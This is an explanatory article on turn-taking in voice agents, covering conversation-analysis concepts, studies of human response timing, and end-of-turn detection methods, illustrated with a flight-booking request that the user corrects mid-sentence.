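# Turn-taking errors in voice agents and action on unfinished instructions

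## What a voice agent must decide while someone is speaking

A voice agent is a computer program that holds spoken conversations with people. Some also carry out tasks, such as changing a delivery address or buying a ticket. Every voice agent needs to know when to speak and when to keep quiet, a problem that researchers call turn-taking. People mostly manage this with little effort, but a voice agent has to decide from the sound as it arrives, often before the user has said enough to make the choice safe.

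Suppose a user tells a voice agent, "Book me a flight to New York... actually, make that Boston," with a 600-millisecond pause before "actually". The request is adapted from one in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents that use outside tools. Many agents assume the user has finished after a fixed length of silence. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes this method as the default for the company's speech-to-speech sessions, and its sample settings use 500 milliseconds. An agent with that setting would end the user's turn 100 milliseconds before the word "actually", leaving it with an instruction that is complete and grammatical but wrong. It would start to say that it will look for flights to New York, talking over the user, and would send a search for New York to the airline's system. If it also has permission to pay,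 it may then book the flight.

This user's behavior is ordinary. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median silence within one speaker's talk in recorded conversations was 0.51 seconds, slightly longer than the setting in the sample.

### Turns, pauses and gaps

The vocabulary for this problem comes from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded everyday talk. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974), the field's founding account of turn-taking, sets out a small system of rules. Speakers build their turns out of units, each of which can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or sometimes one word. Listeners can usually predict where a unit will end. That point is called a transition-relevance place, where a change of speaker is legitimate. If the current speaker has picked the next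 one, for instance by asking somebody a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak there. Otherwise anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody does, the current speaker may continue, and the same rules apply at the end of the next unit.

A turn is a stretch of talk, including any pauses, during which one speaker holds the floor (the recognised right to speak). It can run through several transition-relevance places, the points where another speaker could appropriately take over, and it ends when the speaker gives up the floor. A silence is a mid-turn pause if the same speaker then continues the turn, and a gap if another speaker takes the next one.

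A pause and a gap can sound the same while they last. Sacks and colleagues note in a footnote that a silence at a transition-relevance place starts as a potential gap and becomes a pause if the person who was talking resumes. So the silence after "New York" can't be classified until someone ends it, but the agent has to choose during the silence whether to treat it as a pause or a gap.

The agent's choice was reasonable under the 1974 rules. "Book me a flight to New York" is a finished unit, and as a request it selects the person addressed as the next speaker. *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak* (2024) points out that transition-relevance places do not depend on what the speaker intends, so the user's unspoken second thoughts about Boston don't change where one falls. Pauses are harder for an agent to handle when they fall where an answer would be appropriate. Had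 the user stopped after "Book me a flight to", the sentence would have been unfinished, and a listener following the rules would have stayed quiet.

An agent's interruption can also hide the fact that the user hadn't finished. If the agent starts talking after "New York" and the user gives way, a recording shows what looks like a complete request followed by a reply, and the user never mentions Boston. Jiang and colleagues count an end of turn wherever the other person takes over. This works because their recordings are of two humans, and the systems under test only mark times on the recording. In a live call with an agent, the same rule would sometimes count the agent's interruption as proof that the user had finished.

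A backchannel is a short sound from a listener, such as "mm-hm", that shows attention without claiming the floor. A barge-in is a user's attempt to take the floor by speaking while the agent is talking. The two can be hard to tell apart at the first syllable, and backchannels are much more common. In *TurnBench*, annotators marked 4.3 backchannels a minute, compared with 2.0 interruptions. Some interruptions fail because the other person keeps talking. Jiang and colleagues leave these failed attempts out of the scoring because nobody can distinguish them from successful ones at their onset. For a voice agent, a barge-in has to be defined by what the user was trying to do. If it were defined by success, an agent that ignored the user would never face one. Some barge-ins don't make a new request. *Easy Turn* (2025), a collection of labelled speech for training and testing turn-taking systems,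 has a separate category for users who just want the system to pause or be quiet, as in "please stop".

Last, a self-correction is when speakers change their own words mid-utterance, as with Boston here. Lin and colleagues distinguish it from a false start, in which the speaker abandons one intention for another. A user who changes New York to Boston still wants a flight and has changed only one detail. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks found in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) that people repair their own talk far more than others repair it for them. An agent that ends the user's turn early therefore cuts off the person most likely to correct the mistake.

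### Three architectures

How much of this an agent can notice depends on its design. The oldest of the common designs is the cascaded system, a chain of separate models. One model transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third model turns the reply into speech. A component called the endpointer decides when the user's turn has ended and the chain should run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system, and its responses were slow and stilted. Each stage adds delay, and a plain transcript omits the intonation and timing of the voice, which may signal that the user has more to say. But engineers can inspect what passes between the stages and see where an error arose, as Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field.

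A turn-based speech model replaces the chain with a single model that takes in and produces audio. It keeps more of the voice and responds faster, but it still waits to reply until the system decides that the user has stopped talking. OpenAI acknowledges that its own model of this type, Advanced Voice Mode, could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn because it relied on silence to detect one. Developers can replace the silence timer with a classifier that estimates from the user's words whether the utterance is complete, but the model has to wait for that estimate before it answers.

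A full-duplex model processes incoming audio while it produces its own, so it never has to stop listening. OpenAI's GPT-Live, for example, chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. Such a model can start replying to "New York", hear "actually", and change course, but whether it uses the correction depends on its training. Xu and colleagues observe that when turn-taking is part of how the model generates speech, a fluent but wrong response is harder to trace to a particular decision.

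To take an action such as booking a flight, the model in any of these designs issues a tool call, a structured request to an outside program. OpenAI's *Function calling*, another developers' guide, describes the sequence. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the details each one needs. The model returns the name of a tool with the details filled in. The developer's application then executes the request and passes the result back, after which the model answers the user or issues another call. Because the application executes the request, it could wait or refuse before doing so.

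In the test by Lin and colleagues, the flight would take one call to search by destination and date and another to book a ticket in the passenger's name. A search only reads information, so searching for the wrong city just wastes a moment. A booking is riskier because it is a state-changing action, meaning it alters something outside the conversation, and the passenger can't undo it just by saying "sorry, Boston" afterwards.

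### Four ways to get the timing wrong

The agent can reply before the user has finished, or wait too long afterward. During its own turn, it can stop for the user when it should have kept talking, or keep talking when it should have stopped.

| What the user does | What the agent should do | The error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses, then goes on | Keep listening | Speaks too early |
| Finishes | Answer | Speaks too late, or never |
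| Says "mm-hm" while the agent talks | Keep talking | Stops |
| Barges in | Stop | Keeps talking |

The agent in the flight example speaks too early. This error is called premature turn-taking, and it happens when the agent treats a mid-turn pause as the end of the turn and starts to respond. The table matches the way Jiang and colleagues score systems. They test whether a system can detect ends of turns and interruptions, and in each task it can raise a false alarm or miss the real event. A detection counts as correct if it comes between a quarter of a second before the event and three seconds after it. Three seconds is generous compared with human conversation, where the next speaker often starts before the last one has finished.

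With only a silence timer and a volume threshold, a developer can reduce one turn-taking error only by increasing another. If the agent waits for a full second of silence before answering, it will interrupt fewer people in mid-thought but respond later to everyone, including those who had plainly finished. If it stops talking at any sound from the user, it will never talk over an interruption, but an encouraging "right" will cut it off in mid-sentence. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the agent needs better evidence about what the user is doing.

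The errors also differ in how much harm they do. A late answer wastes time, and a needless stop is a nuisance. When the agent speaks too early or keeps talking when the user interrupts, the user may never get to say something they wanted to say. Errors are more serious still for an agent with tools, because if it wrongly judges that the user has finished, it may act as well as speak.

### Errors of speech and errors of action

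An agent makes an error of speech when it talks or falls silent at the wrong moment. It makes an error of action when it issues a tool call with details that the user has already replaced or has not finished giving. Either error can easily occur without the other, although both occur in the flight example.

In one scenario from Lin and colleagues, the user asks about a flight to Rome on June 1 and then, in the same utterance, changes this to Milan on June 3. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 seemed to wait for the user to finish, since it first spoke 2.56 seconds afterward. But it had sent its tool call, with Rome as the destination, 2.27 seconds before the user finished. Ultravox, an open-weight model, began talking about a passport number 1.36 seconds before the user finished, but it got the details of its calls right. Its first call also went out 0.18 seconds early, so an early call is not always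 wrong. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime got both the timing and the details right.

The cascaded system in the comparison waited for the user to finish before it called a tool or spoke, but it still used Rome. Its speech recogniser had finalised the transcript before the correction arrived, so the language model never received the word "Milan". Measured only on timing, the system's one fault was slowness. A single scenario can't show how often this happens, but it is enough to show that the timing of an agent's speech is a poor guide to what the agent has done.

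A design from the chip company NVIDIA produces the opposite pattern on a larger scale. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a full-duplex model talks with the user and a text model handles the tools. On the same set of recordings, the full-duplex model had an interruption rate of 51 to 54 percent, typically because it said something like "Okay, I am here" at a pause. Such interruptions do the user little harm if the system then carries out the right request, and the paper reports that the eventual tool call usually still covers the whole request because the full-duplex model keeps listening while it speaks. However, even with the better of two text models, an automated judge found that the replies fulfilled the request in only 67 percent of scenarios, and that figure does not distinguish calls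 sent too soon from words the system misheard.

Xu and colleagues express the general point as two questions: has the speech stopped, and is there enough evidence for an action to depend on the current interpretation? A system can answer them at different times. At the pause after "New York", an agent could say "New York, sure" and even run the search, but hold back the booking. The commit point is the moment at which a system lets a prepared state-changing action run, and it need not coincide with the end of a silence.

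The same split applies when the user interrupts the agent. Xu and colleagues note that stopping the agent's speech and cancelling an action it has prepared are separate decisions. A user who says "actually" and hears the agent go quiet will probably assume that the New York booking is cancelled, when it may still be going through.

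## How people time their turns

People in conversation usually answer each other within a fraction of a second. The most often quoted figure is a gap of 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of one syllable. Some careful measurements match that figure, but others range from a gap of half a second to an overlap of more than a quarter of a second. These differences matter for building machines that respond at human speed.

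### What researchers have timed

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) compared ten languages, some of them small and unwritten. It timed answers to yes/no questions in video of natural conversations, counting a nod or an audible intake of breath as the start of an answer. The average answer began 208 milliseconds after the question ended. Japanese speakers were the fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, averaging 469, so every language was within roughly a quarter of a second of the overall average. The same things made answers faster everywhere. According to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, people confirmed faster than they denied, and they answered faster when the questioner was looking at them.

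Yes/no questions are convenient to time because they call for an answer, but they are also easy to answer. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015), a review of the field, reports that questions with words like "who" or "where" took longer to answer in unpublished data from the same study. The study's ten languages also may not cover the full range of response times. *Expanded transition spaces* gives an average of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of Australia, though this comes from only 62 pairs and a different method. By contrast, *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages with an average of just 59 milliseconds.

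Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, timed every change of speaker, not just those that followed a question. They used Dutch conversations, by telephone and face to face, and recordings of Scottish and Swedish pairs in which one person described a route for the other to draw on a map. The most common interval in all three collections was a gap of about 200 milliseconds. But in about 40 percent of the changes, the second speaker started before the first had stopped, and in fewer than 1 percent, the second speaker started within 10 milliseconds of the first one stopping.

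In the Dutch data, the typical gap between speakers depends heavily on the statistic used. Across 43,374 changes of speaker, the most common gap was about 200 milliseconds, the median was 111, and the mean was 8. The mean is so low because overlaps count as negative gaps and cancel out the positive ones. Without the overlaps, the median gap rises to 318 milliseconds.

### Why the *TurnBench* figures look different

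People started much earlier in the recordings that Jiang and colleagues made for *TurnBench*. The median change of speaker came 281 milliseconds before the first speaker had finished, or 151 milliseconds before when excluding interruptions that took the floor. In the table, a minus sign means that the next speaker started before the previous one had stopped.

| Source | What was timed | Statistic | Result |
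| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stivers and colleagues | Answers to yes/no questions | Mean | 208 ms |
| Heldner and Edlund | All changes of speaker | Most common value | About 200 ms |
| Heldner and Edlund | All changes of speaker | Median | 110 to 130 ms |
| Jiang and colleagues | All changes of speaker | Median | −281 ms |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same, without interruptions | Median | −151 ms |
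| Jiang and colleagues | Changes without overlap | Median | 380 ms |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mid-turn pauses | Median | 510 ms |

Most of the difference comes from overlap. In *TurnBench*, 64 percent of speaker changes began before the previous speaker had stopped, so the median gap was negative. *TurnBench* recorded 106 voice actors in pairs who, where possible, already knew each other. Each pair received a type of conversation and a starting topic. Some had to argue and others had to solve a problem together, and people often cut in when doing either. The instructions never mentioned interruptions, but the conversations were still probably livelier than a customer's call to an airline.

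When the actors didn't overlap, the median gap between their turns was 380 milliseconds, close to the 360 milliseconds that Jiang and colleagues calculated for Switchboard, an older collection of American telephone calls. The actors' median is longer than 200 milliseconds mainly because it excludes overlaps, as does the 318-millisecond median in the Dutch data.

Estimates also depend on the method of measurement. Jiang and colleagues put the share of overlapping speaker changes in Switchboard at 43 percent, while Levinson and Torreira put it at about 30 percent after analysing 348 of the same calls. Such a large difference within one collection is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as a constant of human behavior.

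### Pauses last longer than gaps

The median mid-turn pause in *TurnBench* was about a third longer than the median gap between speakers. Heldner and Edlund also found that pauses tended to be longer, with medians of 580 milliseconds in the Scottish recordings and 640 in the Swedish, compared with 470 and 520 for gaps. Part of the difference in their data is an artefact of their software, which counted gaps as short as 10 milliseconds but ignored silences under 180 milliseconds within one person's speech, because consonants such as "p" and "t" contain brief silences.

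The artefact does not affect the longer silences that matter to an agent with a silence timer. Heldner and Edlund's counts imply that about 60 percent of silences longer than half a second were pauses, in both the Scottish and the Swedish recordings. For silences longer than a second, the share was still 57 to 60 percent. So a longer silence is hardly better evidence that the speaker has finished. An agent that waits longer will interrupt fewer people, but only because fewer pauses last that long.

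The turn-taking rules that Sacks and colleagues described would produce this pattern. The other person has the first right to speak at the end of a possible turn, so a speaker has to leave time for an answer before resuming. Silence after a complete sentence is therefore especially hard to interpret, since a speaker with more to say may wait there briefly.

### Planning before the other person has finished

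A gap of 200 milliseconds is too short for a person to think of a reply and start saying it. In the picture-naming experiments that Levinson and Torreira reviewed, people took about 600 milliseconds to begin saying a single word. They spent roughly 175 of those settling what to say, 75 finding the word, and 350 working out its sounds and how to pronounce them. They needed 740 to 800 milliseconds to start naming two objects, and about a second and a half to start a simple sentence about a scene. Someone who answers within 200 milliseconds must therefore have started planning while the other person was still talking.

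Levinson and Torreira describe a quiz that Bögels and colleagues used to test when people start planning an answer. Some questions gave the key clue early, for instance by mentioning "007" near the start, and others left it to the end. Brain recordings showed activity associated with producing speech within half a second of the clue, even when much of the question was still to come. To check whether listening alone could explain this activity, the researchers ran a second experiment in which people heard the same questions but only had to remember them.

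Some evidence supports later planning. In another experiment, people did a second task while they listened and prepared to speak, and they did worst on it about half a second before the incoming turn ended. Levinson and Torreira give this result less weight because what the participants had to say did not depend on what they heard.

A more difficult objection is that a short gap in a corpus may not be good evidence of how fast anyone planned a reply. *Overrated gaps* examined transcripts of Dutch, German and English conversations and found that many stretches of speech contained only one or two words, too few for the next speaker to plan a full response. Often the next speaker wasn't responding to those words but continuing something they had been saying before. The objection has less force for the study by Stivers and colleagues, because the answer to a question can't be a continuation of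 what the speaker was already saying. Early planning still looks like the best explanation for fast answers, but the overall distribution of gaps is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

### Projection or reaction

A listener who has a reply ready still needs to know when to start. Sacks and colleagues thought listeners use the structure and content of a turn to predict where it will end, which they called projection. The rival view is that listeners react to a signal in the speaker's voice as the turn ends, or to the silence that follows.

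Heldner and Edlund argue that people time some of their turns by reacting to the end of the previous one. People need at least about 200 milliseconds to respond to a signal, even with a prepared vowel, and 41 to 45 percent of the intervals they measured were longer than that, so those speakers had time to react. Heldner and Edlund also doubt that listeners can predict to a fraction of a second when someone will stop, even when they know what that person is about to say. On this view, projection helps people prepare a reply, and it may cause overlaps when a listener has heard enough and comes in early.

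Levinson and Torreira object that 200 milliseconds is far too little time to react to silence. A listener needs about that long to tell a real silence from the brief silence inside a consonant. Choosing between two prepared responses takes another 350 milliseconds, for a total of 550 milliseconds, yet 70 to 82 percent of Heldner and Edlund's intervals were under 500 milliseconds. This is a convincing argument against silence as the main trigger, but it does not address the possibility that listeners react to the sound of the last syllables. The two sides largely agree on that point.

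De Ruiter, Mitterer and Enfield (2006), in *Projecting the end of a speaker's turn*, tested which features of speech listeners use to predict when a turn will end. They took 108 turns from recorded Dutch conversations between friends and asked people to press a button at the moment they expected the speaker to finish. The sound cut out as soon as they pressed, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. Sixty people heard some turns unaltered, some with the pitch flattened to a monotone, and some with the words blurred beyond recognition but the melody intact.

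When the speech was unaltered, people pressed a button an average of 186 milliseconds before the end of turns that averaged 2.9 seconds. Flattening the pitch made no difference, but removing the words made people much less accurate. De Ruiter and colleagues concluded that words and grammar are necessary, and perhaps sufficient, for projecting the end of a turn, and that intonation is neither necessary nor sufficient.

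Although the average doesn't show it, a group of listeners pressed too early in many of the longer turns, at a point where the sentence could have ended. In one example, they pressed about two seconds before the speaker finished. Pauses also misled listeners, but the Dutch "eh", like the English "uh", helped prevent this. Listeners were twice as likely to cluster their presses at a pause if there was no "eh" before it. In seven turns, the pitch rose or fell sharply at a point where the grammar was complete. For these turns, the natural melody made listeners press at least a quarter of a second earlier than they did with flat pitch.

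This last result suggests that intonation does matter when the words leave more than one possible ending. Bögels and Torreira (2015) tested this in *Listeners use intonational phrase boundaries to project turn ends in spoken interaction*. They recorded Dutch questions in a short and a long version, equivalent to "So you're a student?" and "So you're a student at Radboud University?" In the short version, the last syllable of "student" was longer and reached a higher pitch. When the researchers spliced this "student" into the long question, listeners often pressed the button there, although more words were coming. When they cut the long question off after its own "student", the sentence was grammatical but had no final melody, and listeners pressed about 400 milliseconds after the sound stopped, compared with about 100 milliseconds when the final melody was present.

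Levinson and Torreira point out that the earlier experiment missed this because flattening the pitch left the length of the syllables unchanged, so listeners could still hear some signs of an ending. Together, the two experiments support the view that words and grammar narrow down where a turn could end, and the sound of the voice helps a listener choose among those points. The evidence is limited to Dutch, though, and to people who only had to press a button.

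Levinson and Torreira combine projection and reaction in a single model. The listener works out early what the speaker is asking for, plans a reply and holds it until the words and the voice both indicate that the turn is ending. Holler and colleagues (2016) ask why people who can predict the end of a turn still so often leave 100 to 300 milliseconds of silence. Under this model, the silence would be the time they take to react to the final cues.

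Neither skill would necessarily have prevented the error with the flight request. The user may have meant New York while saying it and changed their mind only afterward, in which case their voice would have given no sign of the change.

### Taking words back

People who start speaking early sometimes misjudge when the other person will finish, but in conversation this rarely matters much. In the Switchboard calls that Levinson and Torreira analysed, both people talked at once only 3.8 percent of the time. When the next speaker began before the first had finished, the overlap lasted a median of about a fifth of a second. Often one of the two stops. Even in real interruptions, the first speaker has some time to finish. Jiang and colleagues found that people who lost the floor kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after the interruption began, about long enough to say "actually, make that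 Boston".

A speaker who says the wrong words can still replace them. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) describe an organised practice called repair, which people use to deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. They avoided the word "correction" because, as Schegloff later explained in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation*, repair does not require an error. For example, someone who stops to search for a name is also repairing their talk. Sacks and Schegloff wrote in a manuscript from about 1971 that "all talk is repairable."

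The 1977 paper separates starting a repair from completing it. If a travel clerk asks "Where, sorry?" and the customer says "Boston", the clerk has started the repair and the customer has completed it. The paper calls the tendency of speakers to repair their own talk a "preference", a term that refers to how turns and sequences of turns are organised, not to what people want. Part of this follows from the turn-taking rules, because the speaker still has the floor when the trouble arises and so gets the first chance to fix it.

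For these reasons, a human listener can easily recover from starting to speak too early. A clerk who says "New York, lovely" just as the customer changes to Boston can say "oh, Boston" and carry on, because both now treat Boston as the destination. If the clerk had already issued a ticket to New York, the mistake would be harder to correct.

### Is human speed the right target?

When speaking, an agent has good reason to stay close to human timing, because people read meaning into delays and an agent that is always slow may sound reluctant. Levinson and Torreira cite research showing that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome replies, and that listeners start to suspect such a reply after about 600 milliseconds. In one recorded call, a man asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answered "Probably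 not" for them.

A reply can also come too quickly. Heldner and Edlund observe that an instant answer to a complex question can sound insincere, and in informal tests in their laboratory, people sometimes found very short gaps before a computer's reply highly disturbing. Human gaps also vary too widely for any fixed delay to reproduce them, so an agent that always answered after 200 milliseconds, the most common human gap, would still not sound much like a person.

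Human speed is a poor target for actions. An agent that matched the *TurnBench* median would start at least half of its turns before the user had finished. If it booked a flight at that moment, it would have to guess the user's last words, which could include a correction such as "make that Boston." Waiting for 200 milliseconds of silence, about the length of a human gap, would not help much. Half of the mid-turn pauses in *TurnBench* lasted longer than 0.51 seconds, so the agent would usually book before a user who was only pausing had resumed.

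People may take longer to act than to reply. The clerk can say "New York, sure" at once and then spend a minute filling in the booking, during which the customer can change the city or the clerk can read it back. The corpora time only the spoken reply. Software that can book a ticket the instant it says "sure" leaves no time for these corrections unless a designer adds some.

A voice agent could usefully copy the way people separate preparing from committing. In Levinson and Torreira's model, a listener can plan a whole reply and discard it without anyone noticing, and commits to it when they begin to speak. An agent that books flights reaches its commit point later, when the booking goes through.

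## Predicting the end of a user's turn

A voice agent can prepare a reply while the user is still talking, but it needs an endpointer to decide when the user has finished. The simplest endpointers only time the silence. Others also use the user's words, the sound of the voice, or a forecast of who will speak next.

### Timing the silence

A silence timer depends on a voice activity detector, which labels each short slice of audio as speech or not. Some detectors only check whether the sound is loud enough, while others are small neural networks trained to recognise speech. When the labels change from speech to silence, a clock starts. If the user speaks again before the clock reaches a set limit, it resets. Otherwise the endpointer ends the turn and the agent responds. OpenAI lets developers set both the limit and the detector's threshold. They can raise the threshold in noisy places so that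 only louder sounds count as speech.

Traditional systems treat a user's turn as over when a silence exceeds a set limit. *TurnGPT* (Ekstedt and Skantze, 2020) gives 700 milliseconds as an example. No limit works well, however accurately the system detects silence, because people's pauses within a turn tend to be slightly longer than the gaps between speakers.

Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, measured pauses in six Turkish video calls. Of 633 mid-turn pauses, 297 (47 percent) lasted longer than half a second, so a half-second timer would have interrupted the speaker during those. To interrupt during no more than 10 percent of the pauses, the timer would have had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn, even when the speaker had clearly finished.

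Silence is still evidence that a speaker has finished, and it is more useful to an agent than to someone studying a recording of two people. Between people, the silence after a finished turn ends as soon as the listener answers, so many of the long silences in a recording are pauses within a turn. When the listener is a waiting agent, the silence after a finished turn continues until the agent speaks, so the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the user has finished. Waiting for this evidence delays the agent's response.

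### When to stop waiting

Raux and Eskenazi (2009), in *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems*, turned this trade-off into a rule. Let *P* be the probability that the user has finished, given everything the agent has heard so far, and let *C* be the cost of cutting in on someone who hasn't finished. The cost of keeping a finished user waiting grows with the silence, so after *t* milliseconds it is *k* × *t*. Speaking is a mistake only if the user has more to say, and waiting is a mistake only if the user has finished, so:

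Expected cost of speaking now = (1 − *P*) × *C*

Expected cost of waiting = *P* × *k* × *t*

The agent should respond once the expected cost of waiting exceeds the expected cost of cutting in. (One sentence in the paper has the comparison backward, but the equations are right.)

*P* rises as the silence continues. Let *p* be the agent's estimate at the moment the silence begins. Raux and Eskenazi assume that a finished user stays silent until the agent responds, and that the lengths of mid-turn pauses follow an exponential distribution. If the average pause lasts *m* milliseconds, then a share e^(−*t*/*m*) of pauses will still be going after *t* milliseconds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

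*P* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × e^(−*t*/*m*))

In their live test, Raux and Eskenazi set the penalty for cutting in equal to the penalty for waiting in a gap that had already lasted five seconds. The table shows how long an agent with these penalties would wait if the average pause were 500 milliseconds, a figure chosen here for illustration.

| Estimate, when the silence begins, that the user has finished | Silence before the agent responds |
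| --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.35 seconds |
| 50% | 0.87 seconds |
| 90% | 0.30 seconds |

The rule improves on a silence timer because the agent's estimate varies from one silence to the next. If the estimate were the same for every silence, the agent would always wait the same length of time, as a timer does.

Raux and Eskenazi tried the rule on a telephone line that gave bus times to the public. Over ten days, the system used the rule in 171 calls and a fixed limit of 555 milliseconds in 148. The rule shortened the average delay by 193 milliseconds. The system also cut in slightly less often with the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

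The estimates did not have to be very good to produce this gain. At pauses, the model was hardly better at classifying silences than always guessing the more common outcome. It was better at estimating how likely each outcome was, which the rule depends on. A separate model made estimates while the caller was still talking or had only just stopped, since someone who answers "yes" to a yes/no question has very probably finished. In tests on recorded calls, this let the system end 30 to 40 percent of turns before the voice activity detector had registered a pause.

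The rule is only as sensible as the penalties it uses. Raux and Eskenazi used the same penalty for every interruption, though they noted that it might vary with what the user had already said. Their system looked up bus times. An agent that can buy tickets could interrupt a user and book a flight to the wrong city, and a fixed penalty for the annoyance of being interrupted doesn't account for the price of that flight.

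### Judging from the words

The estimate *p* can come from the user's words. Ekstedt and Skantze built TurnGPT by training GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word from the words so far, to predict changes of speaker as well. They added a marker for each speaker to its vocabulary and inserted the markers into dialogue transcripts wherever a new turn began. After training on these transcripts, the probability that a marker would come next served as the probability that the turn could end at that word.

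TurnGPT takes in the earlier conversation, so it can use context as well as grammar to predict when a turn will end. In an example from the paper, one person says "yesterday we met in the park" and the other asks "okay, when will you meet again?" "When will you meet" is a complete question, but an unlikely one to ask about people who met yesterday. An older kind of network gave a fairly high probability that the turn would end at "meet", but TurnGPT did not. TurnGPT's balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.91 for dialogues with an assistant, many of them written by crowdworkers, and 0.82 for spontaneous speech.

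Many voice agents use a simpler text classifier that labels a transcript as complete or incomplete. *FireRedChat* (2025), a full-duplex voice system, uses one trained on about 830,000 examples, both whole utterances and fragments cut from them. Such a classifier should recognise "Book me a flight to" as incomplete. But its training data label every whole utterance as complete, so it will probably label "Book me a flight to New York" as complete even if the user has more to say.

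Researchers at Uniphore found that words alone can be a very poor guide to when a turn ends. In *Less can be More*, Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) built a detector with three inputs: the general sound of the speech, a few measures of pitch and silence, and a running transcript. They trained it from scratch on every combination of these and tested each version on 5,000 turns from English call-centre conversations. With the transcript alone, the detector signalled the end of the turn too early more than five times per turn on average. The best version, which used sound, pitch and silence but no transcript, gave its first signal too early in 7.8 percent of turns and had a median delay of 400 milliseconds. Adding the transcript raised the share of turns with an early first signal to 10.7 percent.

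These turns typically lasted 10 or 11 seconds, long enough to contain several complete sentences, each of which looked like the end of the turn. The researchers acknowledge that the design also put the text at a disadvantage. Their detector used the transcript 25 times a second, even while the person was talking, whereas most text-based endpointers use it only after a silence has begun.

Bayrak and colleagues tested predictions made from text at the start of silences, using a Turkish model of the TurnGPT type. They measured how well each method ranked real ends of turn above pauses, on a scale where random guessing scored 0.477 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The text model scored 0.625. Four simple timing measures, such as how long the person had been speaking, scored 0.644 without using any words, and timing and text together scored 0.673. In a simulation, adding the text model to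 a silence timer saved only about 0.09 seconds per turn at the same rate of interruption.

On the bus line, by contrast, the words were Raux and Eskenazi's most informative clue, probably because callers were answering narrow questions such as "Where do you want to go?", which can be fully answered with the name of a stop. Text should help an agent most when its question has limited what the user can say, and least when the user is explaining something at length.

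### Listening to the voice

LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection*, a product announcement from a company that makes software for voice agents, uses an example similar to the flight request. A customer says "I would like to order one large pizza" and pauses. Some customers have finished, while others will add "and a garlic bread". The transcript at the pause is the same in both cases, so a text model can't tell them apart. LiveKit argues that people do so effortlessly from intonation, pitch and rhythm. This is partly right, since Dutch listeners did use the length and pitch of a final syllable to judge whether a question was over. But an afterthought, like the change to Boston, may not be detectable from how the speaker sounded before the pause.

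Audio-based endpointers come in two main forms. The first, which includes the open model SmartTurn, runs when a voice activity detector finds a pause, and uses the speech recorded up to that point to classify the turn as complete or incomplete. The second, a frame-level detector, scores how likely the turn is to be over many times a second, during both speech and silence, and ends the turn when the score stays high for long enough. It can therefore revise its estimate as a pause goes on.

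Training data can greatly affect how often a detector fires before a turn has ended. Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training*, trained the same small frame-level detector twice, once on 10,000 turns from call-centre conversations and once on 10,000 single utterances addressed to machines. They tested both versions on four sets of recordings. On new call-centre turns, the version trained on conversation fired too early in 19 percent of cases and the other version in 72 percent. On a separate collection of conversations, the figures were 7 and 45 percent. Conversational training also helped with short voice commands. The researchers attribute the difference to the conversational turns containing about 60 percent more pauses, which gave the detector more examples of silences that did not end a turn. They chose the best threshold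 for each test set, so both versions would probably do worse in real use.

The endpointer has to convert the score into a waiting time, whatever method produced it. In OpenAI's semantic mode, a classifier estimates the probability that the user has finished, and the timeout is based on that estimate. The agent waits longer after speech that trails off in "ummm" than after a definite statement, and a setting called eagerness adjusts the maximum wait. *Phoenix-VAD* (2025) describes a cruder version with a short timer for complete requests and a long one for incomplete requests.

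LiveKit's system also has a minimum and a maximum wait. *Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents* (Campbell, 2026) gives a sample configuration of 0.3 and 2.5 seconds, with an option that adapts the wait within that range to the user's pauses. The maximum keeps the agent from waiting indefinitely, but with this configuration a user who pauses for three seconds in mid-sentence loses the turn, even if the sentence sounds unfinished.

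LiveKit claims that its current detector, which combines sound and meaning, cuts in on 9.9 percent of pauses at an average delay of 300 milliseconds and 4.5 percent at 600. The company tested the detector itself, on its own benchmark, and calls the problem "solved" for agents built on its platform. *Voice-Light* (2026) describes another voice agent, whose developers wanted a detector that cut in on at most 5 percent of pauses, caught at least 70 percent of finished turns, and responded within 800 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases. None of the detectors they tested met all three requirements. The two sets of results come from different recordings, so they don't directly contradict each other, but developers should be cautious about treating endpointing as solved.

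### Forecasting both speakers

Voice activity projection (VAP) predicts when each person in a conversation will be speaking over the next two seconds. Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) introduced the method in *Voice Activity Projection*, partly to avoid labelling turns by hand. The model learns from recordings of two people by predicting what comes next and comparing its prediction with the rest of the recording.

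At each moment, the model divides the next two seconds into four periods of 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds. The later periods are longer because speech further ahead is harder to predict exactly. In each period, each of the two people is either mostly speaking or mostly silent, which gives eight yes-or-no values and 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns. The model assigns a probability to every pattern.

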